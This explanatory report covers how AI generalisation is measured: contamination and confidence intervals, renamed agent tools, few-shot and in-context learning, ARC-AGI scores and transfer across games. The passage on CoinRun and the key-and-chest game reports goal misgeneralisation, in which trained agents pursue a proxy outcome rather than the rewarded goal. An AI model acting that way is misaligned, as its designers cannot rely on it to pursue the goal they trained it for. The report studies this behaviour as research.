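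The interval would be wider if the questions came in groups. In the extreme case, where each set consists of five versions of each of 100 templates and the model gets all five versions of a template right or all five wrong, each set has only 100 independent results. The interval then runs from −1.8 to 15.8 points, which includes zero.

Even with independent questions, the interval doesn't say what caused the drop. Several explanations remain:

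- The model memorised public questions or near copies of them.
- Its developers trained it on the public test's style, which the new questions do not quite reproduce.
- They chose the model version or the prompt that scored best on the public questions.
- The new questions are harder, despite the matching, or have more wrong answers in their key.
- Someone compared many models and reported the one with the largest drop.

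The size of the drop also doesn't show how many questions leaked. If the model would get 85% of the 500 public questions right without having memorised any, and had memorised a random share $m$ of them, its score would be $0.85 + 0.15m$. A score of 92% would require $m$ to be about 47%, or 233 questions. If it had memorised only questions it would otherwise have got wrong, 35 would be enough.

Finding no drop is ambiguous too. If the model scored 90% on both sets, the interval for the difference would be 0 ± 3.7 points, so a small effect of memorisation could go unnoticed. A model trained heavily on the format could also do equally well on old and new questions.

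### Renaming an agent's tools

Researchers can isolate some of the effect of an agent's practice with a format by changing the interface but not the task. Developers often fine-tune an agent on records of a stronger model completing tasks. This could teach the agent what each tool does, or only which command usually comes next. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the tools in 16 environments, once with synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and once with meaningless symbols. The agent still received a full description of each tool, and the tools worked as before.

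| Environment | Model | Original names | First set of new names | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop, AgentBench version | AgentLM-14b, fine-tuned on such records | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| | GPT-3.5, without this fine-tuning | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| | GPT-5-mini, without this fine-tuning | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| Online shop, AgentGym version | Qwen3-14B before fine-tuning | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
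| | Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| Science tasks, AgentGym | Qwen3-14B before fine-tuning | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| | Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |

AgentLM's score in the shop fell almost to zero when the names changed. Other fine-tuned agents kept using old commands even after receiving messages that the commands were invalid. But fine-tuning sometimes taught more than the names. Qwen3-14B gained 79 points in the AgentGym shop with the original names and over 70 with either set of new ones. On the science tasks, it gained 27 points with the original names, but only 14 and 4 with the new ones.

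The comparison with the same model before fine-tuning makes this convincing. A drop after renaming doesn't by itself prove that training taught the old names, because new names can also make a task harder. For example, GPT-5-mini failed almost completely in one version of the shop, even though the researchers had not fine-tuned it on these records.

Gu and colleagues also offered agents both names for each tool at once and counted which they used. For $K$ tasks, their measure of reliance on the original interface is

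$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\right)$$

where $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ and $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ are the number of times the agent used each kind of name on task $k$. A value of 1 means no preference. In a simulated household, the value was 15.5 for a fine-tuned AgentLM model and 0.96 for GPT-3.5. But in the online shop, where AgentLM's score had collapsed, the same measure was 1.00. An agent's preference between two available names is therefore not a reliable guide to how it will cope when the old name is gone.

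An agent that passes this test has learned more than a list of commands, but it may still depend on one particular shop's layout or on the kinds of tasks used there, because renaming changes neither.

### What the remedies can rule out

Each common safeguard addresses only some of the ways in which a test can be familiar.

| Safeguard | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data for matching strings | Verbatim copies in the data searched | Paraphrases, translations, images and any data the developer withholds |
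| Keeping the test private | Copying from public web pages | Leaks, similar public questions and practice on the format |
| Using questions written after training ended | The exact new question in the training data | Older questions much like it, and any later training or web access |
| Generating variants | Success by repeating one stored answer | Practice on the template, and changes in difficulty |

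String search is the only one of these methods that examines the training data directly. A match shows that the item was there, but finding no match is much weaker evidence that it was absent. If the data contained a nearly identical problem, with Tom's pens in place of Mia's eggs, a search for long identical passages would miss it.

Private tests lose some of their protection with use. Another organisation's model usually runs on its developer's servers, so testing it sends the questions to the developer unless the two sides arrange otherwise. Developers can also fit a model to the test without seeing the questions, by repeatedly testing new versions and keeping the one that scores best.

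A training cutoff date is useful only if it covers every stage of training. A model whose pretraining data end in January may have been fine-tuned in June, and an agent with a browser can look up answers published after training ended. Topics may also change over time, so a model could score lower on recent questions because they are harder or concern unfamiliar events.

Variants of existing test questions work best when researchers can check that the change has not altered the difficulty, for example by giving both versions to people or to a model that has not trained on the originals. A good score on the variants is strong evidence against simple recall. To find out whether the model needed practice on that kind of question, researchers have to control its training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did when they removed the sketches and retrained CLIP.

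## What does learning from a few examples show?

A model's score on a few-shot test depends on what it learned in earlier training as well as on the handful of task examples the test supplies. People often cite good scores as evidence that a model can quickly learn something new, but "few" refers only to the examples in the test.

### Classifying new kinds of image

In an N-way K-shot test, a network sorts images into N classes that were absent from its training, using K labelled examples of each. The labelled examples form the support set, and the images to classify are the queries. A 5-way 1-shot test supplies five labelled images, and guessing would score 20%. Researchers repeat the test with many random choices of classes and average the results. They often use miniImageNet, which splits 100 ImageNet classes into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for the final test.

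Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, trained a network $f$ to turn each image into a code, a short list of numbers. The prototype of class $k$ is the average code of its $K$ support images:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x_i^{(k)})$$

The closer a query's code is to a prototype, the more probable that class becomes:

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\|f(x) - c_k\|^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\|f(x) - c_j\|^2}}$$

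Suppose the new classes are otters and badgers, with two examples of each and codes of two numbers. The otters have codes $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$, so their prototype is $(1, 1)$. The badgers have codes $(3, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$, so their prototype is $(3, 2)$. A query with code $(2, 1)$ has a squared distance of 1 from the otter prototype and 2 from the badger prototype. The probability that it is an otter is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1} + e^{-2})$, or 73%.

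The network trains on random selections of the training classes, arranged like the test. Gradient descent changes $f$ to raise the probability of the right class for each query. During the test, $f$ stays fixed and the network only computes new averages.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) instead let the weights change during the test. Their method, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (MAML), looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough to learn a new task. For each practice task $i$, it first takes a step on the support set:

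$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

It then changes the starting weights to reduce the loss on the queries after that step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i')$$

An example with a single weight shows how MAML differs from ordinary training. One task has the loss $2\theta^2$ and another has $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 4)^2$, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and the same losses for support and queries. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the losses, which gives $\theta = 0.8$. MAML gives $\theta = 4$, because that value already solves the second task and one gradient step on the first task takes the weight to 0, which solves that task too.

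On miniImageNet with one example per class, MAML scored 48.7% and prototypical networks 49.4%. With five examples, they scored 63.1% and 68.2%.

### Simple baselines catch up

Practising few-shot tests mattered less than these results suggested. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on the training classes, froze its features and fitted a new output layer to the support set. They also tried a version that compares the directions of codes (cosine similarity). They gave every method the same ResNet-18 network and five examples per class, and tested each on new miniImageNet classes and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs.

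| Method, trained on miniImageNet | New miniImageNet classes | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, new output layer | 74.3% | 65.6% |
| The same with cosine similarity | 75.7% | 62.0% |
| Prototypical network | 73.7% | 62.0% |
| MAML | 65.7% | 51.3% |

The ordinary classifier matched or beat both specialised methods on familiar kinds of image, and its lead grew when the new classes came from another domain.

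*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) made the test more varied by using ten image collections and varying the number of classes and examples. Two of the collections, traffic signs and everyday objects from COCO, were used only for testing. Training on the other eight collections instead of ImageNet alone did not always improve results. It helped most on handwritten characters and drawings, which were in the wider training set and look least like ImageNet photographs.

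In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested what MAML's steps at test time contribute. When they let only the last layer change, accuracy stayed almost the same. MAML had therefore mostly learned features that already suited the new classes, as the ordinary classifier does. A good few-shot score on images is mainly evidence that the features learned in training fit the new classes.

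### Examples in the prompt

GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, made few-shot testing common for text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put examples of a task into the model's input, followed by a new case, and let it continue the text. This is called in-context learning, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word.

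Examples often helped considerably. GPT-3 solved 34.2% of three-digit additions with no examples and 80.4% with 50. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of these problems and found only 17. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which also suggests the model was calculating more than recalling answers. But it solved only 9.3% of five-digit additions.

These results do not show that GPT-3 learned addition from the examples, because its training text contained plenty of arithmetic. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises one it already knows. The second possibility has a simple mathematical form. If the model already knows a set of tasks $t$, it can use the examples only to work out which one applies:

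$$p(y \mid x, \text{examples}) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid \text{examples})$$

A model that works this way could look like a fast learner while being unable to do any task outside its set.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found evidence that language models use examples to retrieve what they learned in training. They replaced the correct labels in examples of classification and multiple-choice tasks with random ones, and accuracy typically fell by no more than about five percentage points. Removing the examples altogether reduced accuracy much more. The examples evidently helped by showing the format, the possible labels and the kind of text involved, while the models relied on their earlier training to connect text to labels.

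Random labels are a mild test, however, because with two classes half of them are still right. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that the effect of wrong labels varied widely between tasks and ways of writing the prompt.

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) used a harsher test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They reversed every label in the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative". A model that follows the examples should then give answers that are wrong by the usual standard. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, but the accuracy of code-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from about 90% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed answer more than three-quarters of the time. Large models also did better than small ones when meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" replaced the real ones, so that only the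 examples showed what each label meant.

These results rule out the possibility that the model only retrieves a task it learned in training, with the labels fixed. But a model that can already tell positive reviews from negative ones has little left to learn when the labels are reversed, so the results are weak evidence that it could learn that distinction from a few examples.

Later work suggests that models can both recognise familiar tasks and learn new ones from a prompt. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured the two abilities separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Small models could recognise a familiar task, and neither more examples nor greater size improved this much, but both improved the ability to learn a new connection between inputs and labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that models could learn new label relationships from a prompt but could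 not fully overcome preferences from pretraining. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) reported in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that models can override many of those preferences when given hundreds or thousands of examples.

### What small transformers learn from regression

To control exactly which tasks a model has met, researchers also train small transformers from scratch on tasks they generate themselves.

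In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on linear functions, $y = w \cdot x$, with a new random vector $w$ in every prompt. Each prompt contained pairs of $x$ and $y$, and the transformer had to predict $y$ for one more $x$. For example, with two inputs, the pairs $(1, 0) \to 3$ and $(0, 1) \to -1$ imply $w = (3, -1)$, so the answer for $(2, 1)$ is 5. On functions with 20 inputs, the transformer was about as accurate as least squares, the standard statistical method. It had learned a procedure that works for new vectors, although they came from the same distribution as the training vectors.

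Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited the number of training tasks to find out when such a procedure appears. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, they drew $M$ task vectors $w_1, \dots, w_M$ once and built every training prompt from one of them, with some noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the answers. The most accurate method for those tasks is an average of the known vectors, weighted by how well each fits the examples:

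$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{m} e^{-E_m / 2\sigma^2}\, w_m}{\sum_{m} e^{-E_m / 2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_m$ is the total squared error of $w_m$ on the examples. The best method for arbitrary new tasks is ridge regression, which estimates the vector afresh:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Suppose each function has one input, the known tasks have slopes of 1 and 3, and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. A new task has a slope of 5, and the prompt contains the pair $1 \to 5$ four times. The weighted average gives almost exactly 3, the nearest known slope. Ridge regression gives $20/4.25$, or about 4.7.

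With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the weighted average and failed on new tasks. Above a threshold (between about 16,000 and 33,000 tasks for functions with eight inputs), they behaved like ridge regression and could solve tasks absent from training. This is surprising because the training objective favours the weighted average, which is still slightly more accurate on the training tasks. So the same architecture can either retrieve or learn, depending on how many tasks it trains on.

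Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the training of a much simpler network exactly. The network has a single layer of linear attention, and its prediction is a linear function of $D(D+1)$ weights, where $D$ is the number of inputs. Each training prompt uses a different task and supplies one equation for those weights, so too few prompts leave some combinations of weights undetermined. For eight inputs there are only 72 weights, far below the threshold in the full transformers. The model helps explain why task diversity matters, but not how much a practical network needs.

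### Which unfamiliar tasks can a transformer learn in context?

In these experiments the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) also tested tasks outside the training distribution in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained transformers on mixtures of function families, such as linear functions and sine waves. Given a prompt from one family, the transformers identified the family and predicted almost as well as a model trained on it alone. They predicted poorly when the function was the sum of a linear function and a sine wave, or a sine wave with an extreme frequency. The transformers could choose between the families but could not reliably learn a function outside them.

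Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, derived a boundary on which linear functions a model can learn from a few examples. If half the training tasks depend only on the first input and half only on the second, the trained model can still learn a task that depends on both, because that task's vector is a combination of training vectors. The set of all such combinations is called the span. A task that depends on a third input lies outside the span and therefore beyond the boundary.

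For tasks tilted out of the span by an angle $\theta$, the expected squared error approaches

$$q\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

as prompts get longer, where $q$ is the number of independent directions that training covered. The first term is the average squared size of the part of the task outside the span, which the model ignores. With $q = 12$ and a tilt of 30°, this adds 3 to the error, compared with 12 for a task entirely outside the span. More examples in the prompt do not reduce it. Kwon and colleagues proved this for linear attention and found the same pattern in a small transformer of the GPT-2 type.

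Tasks inside the span can be formally out of distribution, since training gives them zero probability. Kwon and colleagues suggest that in-context learning's apparent OOD successes occur because the test tasks lie inside the span. This explanation fits their model well, but it concerns combinations of linear task vectors and does not predict success on every combination of familiar functions. Yadlowsky's transformers, for example, failed on the sum of a line and a sine wave.

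The span of the training vectors also cannot fully explain generalisation on linear tasks. Goddard and colleagues (2025) drew training vectors from one patch of a sphere and found that transformers generalised beyond the patch only when it was large enough. Even a small patch spans every direction, but it represents some of them very weakly.

In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) account for the strength of each direction. They derive the error for any combination of training and test distributions, again for linear attention. A simplified version of their measure divides the variance of the test tasks in each direction by the variance of the training tasks in that direction, and a higher score means a worse match. If training tasks have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, test tasks with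 a variance of 1 in both score 0.25 in the first and 4 in the second.

More training tasks reduced the error when the test tasks matched the training distribution, but could increase it when the test tasks concentrated on directions that were weak in training. A plausible reason is that additional tasks give the model a better estimate of which directions are rare, so it discounts them more. The number of training tasks alone is therefore a poor guide to test error. Letey and colleagues also found that their full measure predicted the performance of nonlinear transformers on regression.

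Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* by updating the weights, as MAML does. They trained small transformers on sets of integer tasks, then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of a new task, subtracting one.

| Earlier training | Accuracy on subtracting one |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Four tasks | 0.3% |
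| Eight tasks, including adding one | 72.2% |
| The same set without adding one | 16.6% |
| Sixteen tasks, including adding one | 21.0% |

Most of the success came from a single related task. The sixteen-task model did worse than the eight-task one partly because it had less practice on each task. Doubling its training raised accuracy to 36.1%, still about half the eight-task model's score. On other new tasks, even the eight-task model learned little from 20 examples, reaching only 8.2% on modular addition and 0% on sorting. These figures are averages of only three runs, and the results for subtraction varied by more than ten points between runs.

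On a second set of tasks, about the properties of permutations, the benefit of pretraining depended on the learning rate used for fine-tuning. The pretrained model beat one without pretraining by 11.7 points at a low learning rate but by only 3.0 at a higher one. A few-shot comparison can therefore understate or exaggerate the value of pretraining if the researchers do not tune both models equally well.

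### Puzzles with a few demonstrations

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are collections of puzzles designed to make this kind of preparation difficult. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first in 2019, alongside a definition of intelligence based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle has two or more demonstrations, usually about three, in which an input grid of coloured cells becomes an output grid. The grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. For example, every output might be a mirror image of its input. The solver has to infer the rule and gets two attempts to produce the output for a new grid.

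Every puzzle has a different rule. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say that solving them requires no language or specialised facts, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Two people who attempted the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but has more complex rules. Two to ten members of the public tried each of its puzzles, and at least two solved it. Every puzzle is therefore solvable by people, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%.

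The first approach to make substantial progress was test-time training, which fine-tunes a model on each puzzle's demonstrations before it answers. With three demonstrations, the method can hide one, train the model to predict it from the other two, and repeat this for each. Rotating the grids or swapping their colours gives more training examples. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) reported up to six times the accuracy of fine-tuned models without this step, reaching 53% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The winning entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 also used test-time training and scored 24% on puzzles that had remained fully private. Its earlier training relied heavily on artificial puzzles.

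CompressARC, a much smaller system, comes closest to learning only from the demonstrations. It starts each puzzle with random weights, has no other training data, and looks for the shortest description that accounts for the demonstrations. With 76,000 weights, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its designers built knowledge into the architecture, but its results show that some of these puzzles can be solved without training on others.

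Reasoning models achieved higher scores by writing out possible rules and checking them. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. A harness, the software around a model, can add further checks. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a harness built by the company Poetiq, which has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, corrects errors and combines several attempts. The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

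These methods benefit because the puzzles, unusually, let a solver test a proposed rule before answering, by checking whether it reproduces all the demonstrations. Poetiq accepted that its solver was specific to ARC-AGI but said the system used to build it was general.

### From 3.0% to 92.5%

In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, the best verified commercial model without an added harness by December was Claude Opus 4.5. The 2026 scores below are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

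| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The test for commercial models has 120 puzzles, so a score of 92.5% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The differences between the last three models could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 3.0% could not.

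Models can now infer an unfamiliar rule from a few demonstrations in this format and apply it to a new grid. Recalling public answers cannot explain scores above 90%, because each puzzle has its own rule and ARC Prize does not publish the test puzzles. Some puzzles may have leaked through earlier testing, but this could explain the whole rise only if a developer had trained on most of the test puzzles, and there is no evidence of that.

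The rise in scores may have depended on extensive practice with similar puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently trained on ARC material. Chollet and colleagues found that it called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, the standard ARC colours, although its prompt gave the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. They argue that the public and private puzzles are similar enough for a model to become specialised in the benchmark without memorising any test item, but they could not measure how much this had raised scores. Changing which number stands for each colour, or how the grids are laid out, would reveal part of the effect. Gu and colleagues made a similar change when they renamed an agent's tools.

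Chollet and colleagues also claim that AI reasoning remains tied to a model's knowledge of a domain in a way that human reasoning is not. The colour example is good evidence of familiarity with ARC, but it does not establish this broader claim. People also bring years of experience with shapes, pictures and puzzles to these tasks, and the study of human solvers did not try to control for that experience.

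A high score is also not evidence of efficient learning, since the number of demonstrations leaves out earlier training and the computation spent on each answer. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the same model scored 88.3% at high reasoning effort and 90.4% at the maximum. The public competition limits computation to $50 for 120 puzzles, about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. The target within the competition's limits is 85%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. The 2025 winner scored far below that, and ARC Prize scheduled the 2026 results for 4 December.

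Success on these puzzles also did not immediately carry over to a different format. GPT-5.6 scored only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, in the same month it reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Part of the gap came from the test software, which discarded the model's older observations during long games, as OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains. GPT-6.2 has since scored above 95% on both.

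## What do agents trained on many games carry over to a new one?

To measure whether experience of some games helps with another, researchers have to test a trained network on a game it has not played. Success at many games, which people often cite as evidence of broad ability, can mean that researchers used one learning algorithm to train a separate network for each game, or that they trained a single network to play them all. Neither result shows that experience carries over to a new game.

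### One algorithm, one network or transfer

In 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from screen images to estimate how much future score each joystick action will bring. It reached roughly the level of a professional games tester across 49 Atari games, using the same algorithm, network design and settings for each. But every game had its own network, which started from random weights, so nothing learned from Breakout carried over to Pong. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that a more recent algorithm, DreamerV3, handles more than 150 tasks with one training configuration but also learns a separate policy for each.

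In 2022, Reed, Zolna and colleagues at DeepMind described Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion weights. They trained it to imitate recorded behaviour on 604 tasks, including Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm, using the same weights for every task. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of them.

Even this need not involve any transfer. A network could learn to recognise which of its $G$ training games it is playing and then use a separate policy for that game:

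$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(g \mid o)\,\pi_g(a \mid o)$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes, $a$ is an action and $\pi_g$ is the policy for game $g$. Such a network could play every training game perfectly, but on a new game it would use the policy for the training game that looked most similar, even if that policy was unsuitable. A language model that only recognises tasks it already knows has the same mathematical form. Real networks probably share more between games than this, but scores on the training games don't measure how much.

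### Small changes to a familiar game

Many Atari games have built-in settings, called modes and difficulties, that change details of play. In Space Invaders, one mode makes the player's shields move. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on one setting of a game and tested it on others. The games' makers had created these variants, so the researchers could not tailor them to a conclusion.

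DQN often did badly on game variants that closely resembled the one it had practised. Regularisation, then rarely used with this type of algorithm, helped it learn more general features, which it could reuse to learn a new variant with less practice. That is a weaker result than playing the new variant well without further training, and Luo and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to report the two abilities separately.

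An agent trained in only one setting can succeed there without learning anything more general. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so they could train agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and test them on new ones. The gap between performance on training levels and on new ones was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and had not quite closed at 16,000. Larger networks and regularisation both narrowed it.

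Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test to 16 games in a benchmark called Procgen. Agents typically needed to train on 500 to 1,000 levels of a game before they could cope with new levels, and on as many as 10,000 to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. In several games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised the score on the training levels, although a larger training set is normally harder to fit. A likely reason is that agents learn skills on easy levels that they need for hard ones.

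Procgen has 16 games, but it measures transfer between levels of the same game, not between games. Researchers normally train a new agent for each game and test it on levels it has not seen. The results show how much variety an agent may need in training before it can play new levels of a game whose controls, objects and goal stay the same.

### Skilful play with the wrong goal

Training on thousands of levels does not help if the feature that matters is the same in all of them. In ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is always at the far end, so agents learn to head there rather than to the coin. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) put the coin in random places after training, the agents still dodged the obstacles but often ran past the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to new conditions but lead it to an outcome other than the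 one its designers rewarded.

In training, running to the end earned the same reward as fetching the coin on every level, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other. More levels of the same kind would not have changed that. Putting the coin in a random place on even a small percentage of training levels made the agents much less likely to miss it.

In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. The training levels had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. On test levels with more keys than chests, agents kept collecting keys they could not use.

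Goal misgeneralisation makes transfer harder to measure, because the result depends on what the test counts. In CoinRun, the agent would appear to generalise almost perfectly if researchers measured how far it ran, but to fail seriously if they counted the coins it collected. An agent that fell into the first pit would also collect no coins, but because it lacked skill. Researchers need to record both skill and outcome to tell these failures apart.

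### Learning a held-out game faster

Researchers can test transfer to a new game by fine-tuning the trained network on that game and comparing it with a network of the same architecture that starts from random weights. Any advantage must then come from training on the earlier games.

Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of Gato's training, including the Atari game Boxing, and then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each. Earlier training on other control tasks generally helped on three of them. But on Boxing, a network that started from random weights did better than every pretrained version, even though Gato played many other Atari games competently. Reed and colleagues suspected that Boxing looked too different from Gato's training data.

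Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) had more success with Multi-Game Decision Transformers. These networks learn from recorded play to predict the next action, given recent play and the score the player went on to achieve. Since the recordings include both weak and strong play, asking for a high score makes the network imitate the strong players. One network played 41 Atari games at close to human level. When the researchers fine-tuned it on a small amount of recorded play from five other games, it learned them better than networks trained from scratch. However, all the games use the same joystick and the same small screen, so the network had already learned much of what a new game requires.

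*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia and several universities, tests the idea on commercial games. The researchers collected videos in which players had displayed a picture of their gamepad on the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. A program read the buttons and joystick positions from this picture, producing 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games. The researchers hid the picture during training so that the network could not read the actions from it. The network takes a single frame and produces the next 16 actions. It cannot follow instructions or plan far ahead.

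Magne and colleagues first tested NitroGen without fine-tuning on 30 tasks from ten games. It completed some tasks in every style of game, but the test mostly did not use new games, and the researchers note that the network may have seen some of the fixed layouts in training. Its success rate did not differ significantly between games with fixed layouts and games that generate a new layout each time. The researchers took this as a sign that NitroGen does more than memorise. However, with only 15 attempts per game, the standard error of a 50% success rate is about 13 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect of memorisation.

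To test transfer, the researchers retrained NitroGen without one game, then fine-tuned it on recorded play of that game. They compared it with an identical network trained on the same recordings with the same amount of computation, but with no earlier training. They did this for two games, a roguelike (a type of game with randomly generated levels) seen from above and a 3D action role-playing game.

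| Held-out game | What the researchers compared | Relative improvement over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | Average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| Action role-playing game | Average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| Action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Combat | 52% |
| | Navigation | 25% |
| | Tasks specific to the game | 5% |

The abstract's "up to 52%" is therefore the best result for one type of task in one game. It is also a relative figure. If $p_0$ is the success rate after training from scratch and $p_1$ the rate with pretraining, the improvement is

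$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_0}$$

A rise from 25% to 38% is a relative improvement of 52%, but only 13 percentage points. A rise from 40% to 44% is a relative improvement of 10%.

Magne and colleagues suggest that the action role-playing game benefited more because games of that type are common in the training data, making up 35% of the hours. Holding out one title still leaves thousands of hours of other games of the same type. The CLIP experiments had a similar problem, since removing near copies of the test sketches left many other sketches in the training data.

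### Playing a new game without further training

A stricter test leaves the weights unchanged. DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team built XLand in 2021 to run such tests on a large scale. A program generates 3D landscapes, objects and goals, such as keeping a sphere near a cube or staying out of an opponent's sight. The researchers trained agents on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, then tested them on games kept out of training, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward on almost every test task that was possible. Earning some reward is a low threshold for success, and the test games combined kinds of object and goal that the agents already knew. But the worlds and the combinations of goals were new, so the agents were not simply repeating a memorised route.

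DeepMind's next agent in this line, AdA (2023), also had to discover rules. In its version of XLand, two objects might disappear when they touched and leave a third in their place, and AdA did not always know which objects would do this. It could attempt a task several times, and although its weights stayed fixed, it kept a memory of earlier attempts. AdA tried out combinations and used the results in later attempts. On tasks that the researchers had designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as people did. The specific rules were new, but they came from a family it had practised, as in the regression experiments on small transformers.

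SIMA (2024), also from DeepMind, plays commercial 3D games. It takes the screen image and a short written instruction, such as "chop down the tree", as input and acts through the keyboard and mouse. The researchers trained several versions of the agent, each on all the games except one, and tested each version on the game it had missed. On average, they did nearly as well on the unseen game as specialists trained on that game alone.

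However, the specialists were a modest baseline, since the version of SIMA trained on every game, including the one tested, beat them by about two-thirds on average. A second problem, which Luo and colleagues point out, is that the researchers had adapted SIMA's image-processing networks to pictures from some of the supposedly unseen games. They had not done so for Goat Simulator 3, so the result on that game is the cleanest evidence of transfer.

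SIMA 2 (2025) is built on Google's language model Gemini. DeepMind tested it on two games it had not trained to play, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft, and it completed more tasks in both than the first SIMA. But web text contains a vast amount about Minecraft, so Gemini had almost certainly learned what to do in that game. In a further experiment, SIMA 2 practised in new games on tasks that Gemini set and scored, and it improved without any human demonstrations.

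ByteDance took a similar approach in *Game-TARS* (2025). Its agent uses only mouse movements, clicks and key presses, so the same outputs work in any computer game. Its training included about 20,000 hours of play, and players described their thoughts aloud during some of it.

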